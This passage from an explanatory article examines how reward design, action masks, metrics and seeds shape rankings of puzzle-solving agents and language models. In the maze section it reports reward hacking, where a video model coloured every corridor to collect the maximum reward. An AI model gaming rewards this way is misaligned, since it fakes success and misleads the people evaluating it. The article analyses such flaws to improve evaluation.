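This is only weak evidence for the partial reward, because the difference was small and there were only three training runs per puzzle. Net has no illegal positions, so the two rewards are identical there, and any difference has to come from the other five puzzles. The paper also describes the marks on rule-breaking squares as part of the partial scheme. If the agents with the iterative reward didn't see those marks, the comparison changed the observation as well as the reward.

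The sparse reward's failure is much clearer, but the discount factor may have contributed to it. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 on the tenth move is worth only about 0.002 at the start. Such heavy discounting does little harm when rewards arrive at almost every step, but it removes nearly all the value of a single reward at the end. Grillo and colleagues used the same factor for all three rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a sparse reward would do with a more suitable factor.

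### What the reward gives away

Both dense rewards compare the board with the finished solution, so the trainer needs the solution to every training puzzle before the agent starts. These solutions are easy to get for logic puzzles, and Estermann and colleagues list this as an advantage of such puzzles because known solutions make it simple to design intermediate rewards. But a reward based on the solution can reveal most of it to the agent.

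On a 4×4 board of black and white squares where a player changes one square at a time, the iterative reward lets the player solve the puzzle without reasoning about the rules, because it shows whether each square is right. The player can switch each square in turn, keeping the change if it earns a point and undoing it if it doesn't. This solves the board in at most 32 moves, although there are 65,536 possible colourings.

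The trained agents couldn't do this during the test, when they saw only the board, so their test scores are a valid measure of how well they solve new puzzles. But the scores don't show that an agent can learn to solve these puzzles from the rules and its own trial and error, because the training was closer to learning from worked solutions. A useful baseline would be a network of the same design trained directly on the solutions, without reinforcement learning.

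Rewarding an agent for matching a known solution also requires that solution to be unique. A container may have many perfect packings, and a reward that compared the agent's packing with just one of them would penalise the others. A designer can avoid both problems by rewarding the agent for each rule it satisfies, which requires only a program that checks the rules.

### Mazes and coloured paths

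*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used rule-based rewards to train a model that takes a picture of a puzzle and generates a short video showing the solution. The puzzles were mazes, Sokoban levels and FlowFree, in which the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid and never cross.

The model first learned from videos of correct solutions. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it made 16 videos for each puzzle, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a sparse reward for success and with dense rewards for parts of the task. They set aside 1,000 new puzzles of each kind for testing.

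| Puzzle | Solved before reinforcement learning | After training with the sparse reward | After training with the dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

If all 16 videos for a puzzle fail, they receive the same sparse reward, and the method learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 2.4 per cent, this would happen for 68 per cent of the puzzles if all were equally hard, and for more if the successes were concentrated in a few easy ones. With a success rate of 66.1 per cent, almost every set of 16 contains both successes and failures.

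The dense reward was clearly better than the sparse one on FlowFree. A test on mazes alone would have missed this, because the difference there was only 0.7 points on 1,000 puzzles, which could easily be luck. The size of the advantage on FlowFree is less certain, since Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they trained with both rewards for the same number of steps.

We can compare the figures in the table because they are all success rates. We couldn't compare returns this way, because a dense reward can give credit for an attempt that makes no progress. The dense FlowFree reward assigns 0.35 to keeping the original dots, 0.30 to connected colours, 0.20 to filling the grid and 0.15 to valid paths between dots. A video in which nothing happens would keep all the dots and score 0.35 without drawing any paths.

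Even a success rate can be exploited. The dense maze reward multiplies a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting the walls. When Zhu and colleagues removed the training penalty that normally keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, the model learned to colour every corridor in the maze. This earns the maximum reward because it connects the start to the goal without crossing a wall.

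Their success test, as they describe it, has the same two conditions, so a fully coloured maze might pass that too. They also measured precision, the share of coloured pixels that lie on the reference path, which would be low for a fully coloured maze. The final model's precision was 82 per cent, so it wasn't simply filling in whole mazes.

### When hints stop short of the optimum

A dense reward can lead an agent to acceptable answers and leave it there. Narayanan and Persson (2026), in *Playing to Par*, trained an agent to divide flat shapes, such as the outlines of machine parts, into four-sided blocks. Engineers use such divisions, called meshes, in simulations, and they want them to be as regular as possible. In a regular grid, four edges meet at every interior point. The irregularity of a mesh is

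I = Σ |number of edges at a point − ideal number|,

summed over all its points. A formula gives a lower limit on I, called par, from the shape's corners and holes alone. A mesh that reaches par is provably as regular as the shape allows, and nobody has to solve the shape first to find that out.

The agent starts with a shape's outline and adds lines and points. Random play reaches par on about 3 per cent of shapes with five or six sides and on none with more than eight. Only the bonus for reaching par is sparse, although Narayanan and Persson call the reward sparse. The agent also earns points along the way for bringing faces closer to four sides, bringing irregularity closer to par and forming well-shaped blocks. Even with these intermediate rewards, an agent trained from scratch with PPO for a million steps reached par on only 7 of 96 new shapes.

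To get past this, Narayanan and Persson built meshes that are optimal by construction, such as shapes made of equal squares. They then removed lines and points until only the outline remained. Reversing these removals gives a complete solution. DeepCubeA's training also worked backwards from the goal, but here each shape has its own goal. The agent learned to imitate the moves in 9,000 such examples, then continued training with PPO. The table gives average counts for the 96 shapes.

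| Training | All blocks four-sided | Usable mesh | Par reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 73.5 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Imitation only | 92.8 | 73.5 | 22.3 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 95.5 | 91.8 | 76.2 |

The agent trained from scratch followed the hints well enough to finish most of its meshes, but few of them were usable or optimal. It did about three quarters as well as the best agent in the table when judged by finished meshes, but less than a tenth as well when judged by optimal ones.

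The gap of 69 shapes at par comes from the examples, which showed one agent the optimal meshes that the other had to find by exploring. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the same reward. Each row comes from a single training run, but repeated runs of the full method differed by fewer than three shapes at par, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

### Does the order of the algorithms change?

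None of these puzzle experiments shows whether changing the reward can reverse the ranking of two learning algorithms. Estermann and colleagues compared many algorithms but gave a reward only at the end. Grillo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each compared different rewards using a single reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The closest evidence comes from other games. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing a player for battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. One was QMIX, a reinforcement-learning method for teams of agents. In the other, a language model read the game environment's source code, wrote a program to play the game and revised the program after trial games. The dense reward gave points for damage and kills, while the sparse reward depended only on the outcome. The table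 shows the share of battles won on a map where eight marines fight nine.

| Reward during development | QMIX | Written program |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 94.8% | 85.3% |
| Sparse | 0% | 55.7% |

On one map, QMIX did better than the program under the dense reward but failed completely under the sparse one. The failure is clear, but QMIX's lead under the dense reward may be luck, because each method was run only three times and the program's results under that reward had a standard deviation of 18 points. On the other three maps, the program won more battles under both rewards.

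This also isn't a comparison of two learning algorithms. The language model could read in the code how to win, so it didn't have to find a win by chance first. For puzzles, someone would still have to train several algorithms with each reward and count the puzzles that each algorithm solves.

Zhang and colleagues also show how returns can mislead. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the written program had an average return of 289.6 with the dense reward and 100 with the sparse one. A return of 100 is the highest possible under the sparse reward and means that every landing succeeded, so the lower number is not a sign of worse performance. They warn that the two kinds of return are "not directly comparable".

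### How to compare agents fairly

Researchers can train agents with different rewards. If an agent never reaches a solution by chance, training it without a shaped reward would only confirm that exploration failed. But researchers should score all the agents on the same unshaped outcome, such as the share of puzzles solved or the makespan of the finished schedule, and choose checkpoints by that outcome rather than by the return. If the two sliding-puzzle agents are scored on the share of boards solved, A does better, with 30 per cent against zero for the other agent.

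Scoring every agent on the same outcome makes the final scores comparable, but each score depends on both the algorithm and the reward used in training. To compare the algorithms themselves, researchers have to train each one with each reward and tune settings such as the discount factor for every combination. If the same algorithm leads under both rewards, the choice of reward doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, which algorithm is better depends on the reward, and researchers should report both results.

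Researchers should also disclose what information went into the reward and the rest of the training, because it varies a great deal.

| Experiment | What the reward requires | Other help in training |
|---|---|---|
| Estermann and colleagues | A check that the puzzle is solved | – |
| Grillo and colleagues, dense rewards | The full solution of every training puzzle | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, dense rewards | A check of the rules | 30,000 videos of solutions |
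| Narayanan and Persson | The lowest possible irregularity of each shape | 9,000 optimal meshes, taken apart move by move |

These differences determine where someone else could use the method. A company that doesn't know the best packing for its past orders can't train an agent with a reward that compares each box's position with its place in the solution. It could still reward the agent for the share of the container filled, which can be measured without a solved example.

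## Which other choices in the setup decide the ranking?

Even when all agents train with the same reward, their ranking can depend on how researchers measure success, which moves the environment allows and when it ends an attempt. For example, Estermann and colleagues ran the main comparison in PUZZLES mostly on the smallest and easiest version of each puzzle, with five seeds per algorithm, a reward only at the end and at most 10,000 steps per attempt. Their main measure was the average number of steps in successful attempts, where lower is better.

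| Agent | Steps per successful attempt | Puzzles solved | Settings solved within the "optimal" bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1,334 | 62.7% | 14 |
| PPO | 1,604 | 61.6% | 8 |
| TRPO | 1,773 | 70.8% | 11 |
| MuZero | 1,808 | 16.0% | 5 |
| Random play | 1,984 | 71.2% | – |
| DQN | 1,999 | 70.2% | 5 |
| Recurrent PPO | 2,342 | 61.1% | 2 |
| A2C | 2,743 | 54.8% | 3 |
| QR-DQN | 2,754 | 56.0% | 2 |

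DreamerV3 ranks first by number of steps; it learns a model of how the puzzle responds to moves and practises inside that model. Four algorithms rank below random play, although DQN trails it by only 15 steps, a negligible gap given DQN's standard deviation of 365. By share of puzzles solved, random play beats all eight trained agents, and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, comes second.

The bound in the last column is an upper estimate of the steps a perfect player would need, and it averages 217. It can be very loose. For the 2×2 sliding puzzle it is 256 steps, while random play takes 54 on average and most trained agents take 3 or 4.

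### Fast only on the easy cases

Averaging steps over only the solved puzzles leaves out an agent's failures. Suppose a test has five short puzzles that take 100 steps each and five long ones that take 5,000. Agent A solves all ten and averages 2,550 steps. Agent B solves only the short ones and averages 100, so it looks about 25 times as fast. If every failure counts as 10,000 steps, the averages are 2,550 for A and 5,050 for B.

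MuZero ranks above random play in the table because the few solutions it finds are shorter, even though it solves 16 per cent of the puzzles and random play solves 71 per cent.

The results for Flip, a relative of Lights Out, are even more lopsided. DreamerV3 solved 8 per cent of the boards, in 1,762 steps on average. Random play solved 88.9 per cent, in 3,138 steps. If an agent solves a share p of its attempts, with s steps per success, and every failure uses up the limit, the total cost per solved puzzle is

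s + 10,000 × (1 − p)/p.

That is about 117,000 steps for DreamerV3 and 4,400 for random play.

The share of puzzles solved has the opposite weakness, because 10,000 steps are enough to solve a tiny puzzle by chance. In Black Box, the player locates hidden balls by firing laser beams into a grid. Random play solved 99.2 per cent of these puzzles and DreamerV3 solved all of them, so the two look almost equal. But random play took 2,206 steps on average and DreamerV3 took 32. If random play has the same chance of success at every step, it would solve only about 7 per cent within 144 steps, the bound for this puzzle, while DreamerV3 would probably still solve nearly all of them.

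### Which puzzles enter the average

The percentages in the table don't all cover the same puzzles. Estermann and colleagues left out five puzzles that no algorithm solved. Their detailed results show that each algorithm's average also leaves out any other puzzle it never solved. For PPO, these are Guess, Towers and Unequal, and counting them as zero lowers its average from 61.6 to about 57 per cent. QR-DQN has eight such puzzles, and counting them as zero lowers its average from 56 to about 44 per cent. An algorithm that never solves a hard puzzle can therefore have a higher published average than if it had solved that puzzle once in a thousand attempts.

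Three puzzles (Netslide, Same Game and Untangle) also count twice, because the average includes them at two sizes.

Long puzzles have the most influence on the average number of steps. In Rectangles, DreamerV3 needs 8 steps and PPO needs 27, but this changes the overall average by only half a step. In Cube, where the player rolls a cube over a board to pick up coloured squares, DreamerV3's successes take 5,068 steps and PPO's take 744, which adds more than 100 steps to DreamerV3's overall average compared with PPO's.

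### What a Sudoku mask gives away

An action mask usually works on the last layer of the policy network. The network gives each move a score z, and the move's probability is proportional to eᶻ. Three moves with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the first move is illegal, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero and raises the other two to 73 and 27 per cent. Tassel and colleagues prefer this to a penalty for illegal moves, because a penalty requires the agent to learn which moves are legal while it learns which are good.

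How much an action mask helps depends on what it excludes. In Jumanji's Minesweeper, InstaDeep masks squares that the player has already opened, which the board shows anyway. For Sudoku, InstaDeep describes the allowed moves as "empty cells and valid digits". The documentation doesn't define a valid digit, but it presumably means one that isn't already in the cell's row, column or box.

The 4×4 Sudoku below, which uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 2×2 boxes, shows what such a mask does. Single numbers are clues, and braces contain the digits the mask allows in each empty cell.

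| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | {2} | {3} | 4 |
| Row 2 | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 4} | 1 | {2, 3} |
| Row 3 | {2, 4} | 1 | {3, 4} | {3} |
| Row 4 | {4} | 3 | 2 | {1} |

The second cell of row 1 must be 2, because its row already has a 1 and a 4 and its column has a 1 and a 3. A player would normally have to work this out, but here the agent can read it from the mask. Five of the ten empty cells have only one allowed digit, and once the agent fills them in, so does each of the other five. The agent can therefore solve the whole puzzle by repeatedly picking a cell with one allowed digit, without comparing rows, columns and boxes.

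The mask also helps a policy that picks at random. Without it, 10 of the 40 ways to put a digit in an empty cell are correct, so a random first move has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The mask leaves 16 moves, including all 10 correct ones, which raises the chance to 62.5 per cent.

A score on Sudoku with a mask that blocks disallowed digits measures different things at different difficulty levels. The mask may leave the agent little to work out on an easy puzzle, but on a hard 9×9 puzzle many cells still have several allowed digits, and the agent has to reason about which one to place.

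The mask in PUZZLES excludes only moves that change nothing, such as moving the cursor right when it is at the right edge. It allows moves that break the puzzle's rules. None of the agents solved a 4×4 Sudoku, with or without this mask. A mask that also excluded rule-breaking moves might not have been enough, because the agent must also steer a cursor from cell to cell.

### Half the steps with a weaker mask

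Even this modest mask greatly changed the results in PUZZLES. Estermann and colleagues trained PPO with and without it, giving the agent either the puzzle's internal state as numbers or a picture of the screen.

| PPO agent | Steps per successful attempt | Puzzles solved | Settings solved within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state, no mask | 1,604 | 61.6% | 8 |
| Internal state, mask | 814 | 81.2% | 21 |
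| Pixels, no mask | 1,619 | 82.8% | 6 |
| Pixels, mask | 1,047 | 79.2% | 10 |

With the internal state as the observation, the mask halved the number of steps and put PPO well ahead of DreamerV3, which had no mask. In the main comparison, only MuZero had a mask, so the ranking partly reflects access to a mask.

Estermann and colleagues suggest that the mask makes exploration more efficient, so the agent finds rewards more often. A cursor that moves at random on an n×n grid runs into the edge on one move in n, which is a third of moves on a 3×3 board and a tenth on a 10×10 board. Part of the gain comes from removing these wasted steps from both training and the final count. The mask probably helps less on large boards, where the cursor seldom meets an edge.

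The most striking case is Pegs, in which the player jumps pegs over each other until one is left. Neither random play nor unmasked PPO solved any boards, but PPO with the mask and the internal state solved 34.9 per cent. The mask made learning possible, but the random baseline in PUZZLES plays without a mask, so we don't know how many boards random play would solve with one. In Jumanji, Bonnet and colleagues let the random baseline choose only among valid moves, which makes the comparison fair.

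The missing baseline also matters for the overall result. The trained agent with a mask solves 81.2 per cent across 34 puzzles, while random play without a mask solves about 75 per cent on the same puzzles. The trained agent's main advantage is that it finishes much sooner.

### Numbers or pixels

Estermann and colleagues conclude that learning from pixels is harder because the agent first has to work out how the picture relates to the state of the game. The step counts support this for the masked agents. Without the mask, though, the pixel agent solved 82.8 per cent of its puzzles and the agent given the internal state 61.6 per cent.

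A likely reason for the gap is that the pixel agent often learned almost nothing and kept playing more or less at random, which works well on tiny boards. In Palisade, a puzzle about dividing a grid into equal areas, the pixel agent solved 99.9 per cent of the boards in 1,412 steps, and random play solved all of them in 1,428. The agent with the internal state took only 939 steps per success but solved 82 per cent, so some of its training runs had probably settled on a routine that got stuck. The two averages also cover slightly different puzzles, but that explains little of the gap.

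For the pixel agents, the mask seems to lower the share solved from 82.8 to 79.2 per cent, again because Estermann and colleagues leave the puzzles an agent never solved out of its average. The unmasked agent never solved Pegs or Unequal, so its average excludes them, while the masked agent's average includes the 37.3 per cent of Pegs boards and 26.5 per cent of Unequal boards it solved. Without these two puzzles, the masked agent's average is about 82 per cent.

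### Removing poor moves from a schedule

A mask can also exclude legal moves that the designer considers bad. Tassel and colleagues do this in their job-shop environment, where the agent can start a waiting job or let time pass.

Their first rule forbids the agent from starting a job's last operation if another job waiting for the same machine will still have more operations to do afterwards. Other rules restrict waiting. The agent may leave a machine idle only if a new job will reach it before the shortest available job could have finished, and that new job must not be on its last operation. After waiting, the agent can't go back to the jobs it passed over until the machine has taken a new one. The environment also forbids waiting when at least four machines have a job they could start, or when at least five jobs could start.

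Tassel and colleagues write that the first rule is "always better". It is for two jobs that run directly after each other, but a third job can change the answer. Suppose a machine is free at hour 0:

- Job A needs it for 5 hours and is then finished.
- Job B needs it for 10 hours and then a second machine for 1 hour.
- Job C arrives at hour 5, needs it for 1 hour and then needs a third machine for 10 hours.

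The best order is A, C, B, with job C finishing at hour 16 and job B at hour 17. The rule forbids A while B is waiting, so the machine must either start with B, which delays C, or stand idle until C arrives. Both choices give a makespan of 21 hours, 24 per cent longer than necessary.

Such cases may be rare, and the rules help a lot on the benchmark. On Taillard's instances, Tassel's environment cuts the average makespan of the fixed most-work-remaining rule from 3,193 to 2,449, and the trained agent reaches 2,203, so about three quarters of the total improvement comes without any learning. Not all of that is due to the removed moves, because Tassel's environment also limits the fixed rule to jobs available at that moment, whereas the earlier version considered all jobs.

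Changing the environment reverses a ranking. L2D's average of 2,604 is 18 per cent shorter than the fixed rule's 3,193, but 6 per cent longer than the 2,449 the same rule achieves in Tassel and colleagues' environment. They reasonably treat this as evidence for the quality of their environment. To measure the quality of a learning algorithm, researchers would have to give L2D and the fixed rule the same moves.

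### When an attempt ends

Estermann and colleagues also tested whether it helps to end an attempt early, once the agent has visited the same state more than ten times. They trained DreamerV3 on ten puzzles, mostly at the easiest level meant for people.

| Time limit in training | Solved with early stopping | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| 100,000 steps | 31.6% | 25.2% |

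Early stopping seems to help only with the longer limit, perhaps because an agent caught in a loop wastes ten times as many steps there before it gets a new puzzle. But about half of the gain comes from one puzzle, Sixteen, in which the player slides rows of tiles into order. Early stopping raised the share of Sixteen boards solved from 23.5 to 57 per cent with the longer limit, but lowered it from 25.5 to 2.9 per cent with the shorter one. There is no obvious reason for such large and opposite effects, so a few lucky or unlucky training runs may be responsible.

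If Sixteen is excluded, early stopping helps at both limits, by about 2 and 3 percentage points. The Same Game results are more convincing because the improvement is similar at both limits. At the shorter one, early stopping raised the share of boards solved from 29.1 to 38.3 per cent and reduced the number of steps from 717 to 54.

### Networks, tuning and search

Comparisons of learning algorithms also depend on the network, which Bonnet and colleagues adapted to each Jumanji environment. The number of times a network repeats a block of its computation before each move can matter too. When Ghugare and colleagues increased this number, performance improved on most of their puzzle and box-moving tasks, often peaking at five repetitions. Two agents with networks of the same size can therefore use quite different amounts of computation per move.

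PUZZLES used default settings to avoid tuning every algorithm, but these settings are not neutral, because they were chosen with other tasks in mind. MuZero's results varied widely, and Estermann and colleagues suggest that it may have needed different settings for each puzzle. Its 16 per cent result applies to one implementation with one set of defaults. Training time also differed, from about 2 to 3 hours per agent with PPO on one graphics card to 10 to 20 hours with DreamerV3 or MuZero.

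Tassel and colleagues tuned their agent with an automatic search over its settings, while the fixed dispatching rules received no tuning. The search used ta41, one of the ten Taillard instances on which they then reported results. The agent's schedule is 3 per cent longer than that of OR-Tools on ta41, and 7.6 per cent longer on average on the other nine. One instance is too few to prove that tuning caused the difference, and the agent came almost as close on another instance, ta49. With the same settings, the agent was 6.5 per cent behind OR-Tools on Demirkol's five instances, which were not used for tuning, so the result doesn't depend on having tuned on a test instance.

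Search at test time can hide differences between networks. On the Rubik's cube, two solvers looked equal with a wide beam search but performed very differently without one. In PUZZLES, MuZero searches before each move and PPO does not. A step count includes each move once, whether it took one pass through the network or many, so a fair comparison also needs the computing time per solved puzzle.

### Few seeds and unlike puzzles

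An agent's score varies from one training run to the next, and testing each run on more puzzles doesn't remove this variation. Suppose five runs of the same algorithm solve 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent of the test puzzles, an average of 60 per cent. Treating that average as a single agent's score on 1,000 puzzles would give a standard error of only 1.5 percentage points, but a sixth run could easily solve everything or nothing.

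A bootstrap interval shows this uncertainty. The researcher draws five results at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, averages them, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval, which in the example runs from 20 to 100 per cent. The PUZZLES results may include such splits. On Dominosa, a domino puzzle, PPO needed 457 steps on average with a standard deviation of 954, while TRPO needed 12 steps in every run, give or take one.

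Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend bootstrap intervals for benchmarks with many tasks and few runs. They resample runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. These intervals can still mislead when there are very few runs. If three runs happen to give the same score, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

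They also recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This prevents a single extreme run from deciding the ranking. Grillo and colleagues used this kind of average for their larger boards. The scores must be on a common scale, such as the share of puzzles solved. Raw returns from Jumanji aren't, because a perfect game of Snake earns 143 points and a solved Rubik's cube earns 1.

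The choice of average can decide which agent comes first. In this example, two agents each have two training runs on four puzzles.

| Agent | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0%, 0% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 70%, 70% | 47.5% | 60% |
| B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

B has the higher mean, but A has the higher interquartile mean, which drops both of A's zeros. A failed puzzle 1 in both runs, so the zeros don't come from a single unlucky run. Someone who needs an agent for puzzle 1 should choose B, but can see that only if the researchers also publish the results for each puzzle.

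## What do puzzle scores show when the agent is a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, it has usually been trained on text about Sudoku and the Rubik's cube, including the rules, human strategies, solver programs and probably some published solutions. The model therefore doesn't have to discover the goal by random play, but a correct answer may come from memory.

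A language model answers in text, so a program has to turn its answer into moves before checking them. Each model can produce only a limited number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that is allowed to run code can write a classical solver instead of working out the moves itself. Depending on the setup, the same puzzle can test memory, deduction, careful bookkeeping or programming.

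### Training on generated puzzles

Reinforcement learning works on language models too. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same puzzle and a program gives each a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to write a model solution. As with the video model on FlowFree, a puzzle teaches the model nothing if all its answers fail.

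Two suites from 2025 supply puzzles for this kind of training. *Reasoning Gym*, by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, has more than 100 generators, each with a program that checks the answers. They cover algebra, logic and graph problems as well as Sudoku and the Rubik's cube. *Enigmata*, by Chen, He and colleagues, has 36 kinds of puzzle in seven categories.

Both groups found gains beyond the training tasks. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks, its scores on the suite's algebra and geometry tasks rose by more than 20 percentage points. Training on generated mathematics tasks also raised its score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by nearly 10 points, though here the training and the test were both in mathematics. Chen and colleagues added their puzzles to the training of a much larger model, which then did better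 on AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, trained one small model on a series of tasks, including 4×4 Sudoku. They first trained it to imitate example solutions for all the tasks, then used reinforcement learning on one task at a time.

| Latest task practised | 4×4 Sudoku puzzles solved |
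|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38% |
| Bandit (choosing the better of two slot machines) | 40% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 43% |
| Sokoban | 48% |
| Rubik's cube, 2×2×2 | 52% |
| Sudoku | 98% |

The model's Sudoku score rose by 14 points before it practised Sudoku, and practice on Sudoku itself added 46 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that Sokoban and the cube helped with the reasoning. However, about a third of the 14-point gain came from the slot machines and the grid, which have little to do with filling in digits. General practice at giving legal answers in the required format could explain much of the rest.

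### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

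Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so on average they shouldn't favour any. But the training method limits how far each update can change an answer's probability, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, which worked well for it, and training made it do so more often. Random rewards brought little or no benefit to Llama and OLMo models.

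Memorization is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6 per cent of the questions word for word, so it had almost certainly seen them in training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

Generated puzzles avoid the problem of test questions leaking into training data, but the mathematics tests used to measure transfer may not. To show that training on puzzles makes a model better at mathematics, researchers would need a control run with random rewards, a second family of models, and mathematics problems written after the models' training data was collected. Without these, a 10-point gain on the MATH benchmark is weak evidence that a model has applied a way of reasoning from puzzles to mathematics.

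### From three scrambling turns to five

Wang and colleagues also tested generalisation to harder instances, using a 2×2×2 cube. Language models explore slowly because each token they generate takes billions of calculations. So the researchers first trained a tiny network, with about 10,000 parameters, to solve the cube by ordinary reinforcement learning. That network then produced 4,000 example attempts, which the language model imitated before practising on its own.

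On cubes scrambled with three turns, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 4 per cent before training, 14 per cent after reinforcement learning alone, and 90 per cent after imitation and reinforcement learning, close to the tiny network's 91 per cent.

The next test used deeper scrambles than those in training.

| Scrambling turns in training | Solved at 3 turns | Solved at 4 turns | Solved at 5 turns |
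|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | – | 58% | 45% |

Wang and colleagues call this extrapolation to unseen complexity, but some of the longer scrambles may be no further from solved than the shorter ones. A 2×2×2 cube has six different quarter turns, since turning the left half is equivalent to turning the right half and then rotating the whole cube. If the generator picks each turn independently from these six, it undoes the previous turn one time in six. About 52 per cent of five-turn scrambles (1 − (5/6)⁴) would then contain at least one turn that undoes the one before it, leaving the cube at most three turns from solved. An agent that could solve every cube up to three turns from solved, and no others, would score at least 52 per cent on five-turn scrambles, more than the model's 45 per cent.

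The four-turn result is harder to explain by cancelling pairs, because only 42 per cent of those scrambles would contain one. Even if the model solved all of these, it must also have solved about a quarter of the others. Measuring each cube's true distance from the solved state would settle the question.

Five turns are far from a full scramble. The 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 positions, and at most about 12,000 of them (a third of one per cent) are within five turns of the solution. Most positions are eight or nine turns away, even if a half turn counts as one. The specialised solvers discussed earlier handle full scrambles of the 3×3×3 cube, which has about ten trillion times as many positions.

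### Sudoku variants that resist memorised methods

For *Sudoku-Bench*, Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) wanted puzzles that a model could not solve by recalling a standard method. They chose 100, of which 15 have 4×4 grids, 15 have 6×6 grids and 70 have 9×9 grids. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are difficult ordinary Sudokus from the Japanese publisher Nikoli. Most of the others add rules. For example, digits may have to increase along a line, or the solver may have to find a rat's route through a maze.

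Many of these variants start with an empty grid, so the solver has to find a "break-in", an insight into how the rules interact that gives the first digit. In *Ascension*, two familiar rules together force five circled digits to increase across the grid, and only a 6 fits in the second circle. An expert found this break-in in about four and a half minutes. None of the language models in the first tests made progress on the puzzle.

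Seely and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the single-shot test, the model gives the whole solution at once. In the multi-step test, it enters one or more digits, receives the updated board and continues, but its first wrong digit ends the attempt.

| Model and test | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, single-shot | 73% | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single-shot | 60% | 13% | 0% | 11% |
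| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-step | 73% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 30B, single-shot | 47% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 30B, multi-step | 7% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The best total, 14 per cent, came from eleven 4×4 puzzles, one 6×6 and two 9×9. Updated boards helped some models on small grids, but Qwen 3 30B went from seven solved puzzles to one. The multi-step rule is strict because a model can no longer correct a digit after entering it.

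Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, warned that a model that solves 5 per cent of the puzzles isn't 5 per cent of the way to solving the benchmark, because the simplest puzzles are solved first. After GPT-5's release, the newsletter Generative AI Art reported that the model had solved 33 per cent of the puzzles, about twice the previous best. It also called GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9×9 puzzle, but o3-mini had already solved two. In March 2026, another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, listed GPT-5 as the leader on the 9×9 puzzles, with 18 of 70 solved (25.7 per cent). GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

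A small model can solve ordinary 9×9 Sudoku. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a network with 42 million parameters to fill in forced digits, guess when there are none, and go back after a wrong guess. It solved 99 per cent of randomly generated puzzles, while five general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, solved none. But the small network can apply only the rules it was trained on, so it couldn't attempt a variant with a rat in a maze.

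### Writing a solver

Seely and colleagues ruled out code and other tools because a solver can finish many of the variants, including *Ascension*, without finding the break-in. On Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench*, a leaderboard from April 2026 for what appears to be the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 per cent on its own. It scored 74.7 per cent when it could state the rules in answer set programming, a language for logical constraints, and pass them to a solver.

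In the second setup, the model must still translate unusual rules from English into exact logic. DeepSeek-V3 had the same help and reached only 21.7 per cent. The higher scores therefore measure how well a model translates puzzles, and they don't show that it can find a break-in. Translation may be the more useful skill in practice.

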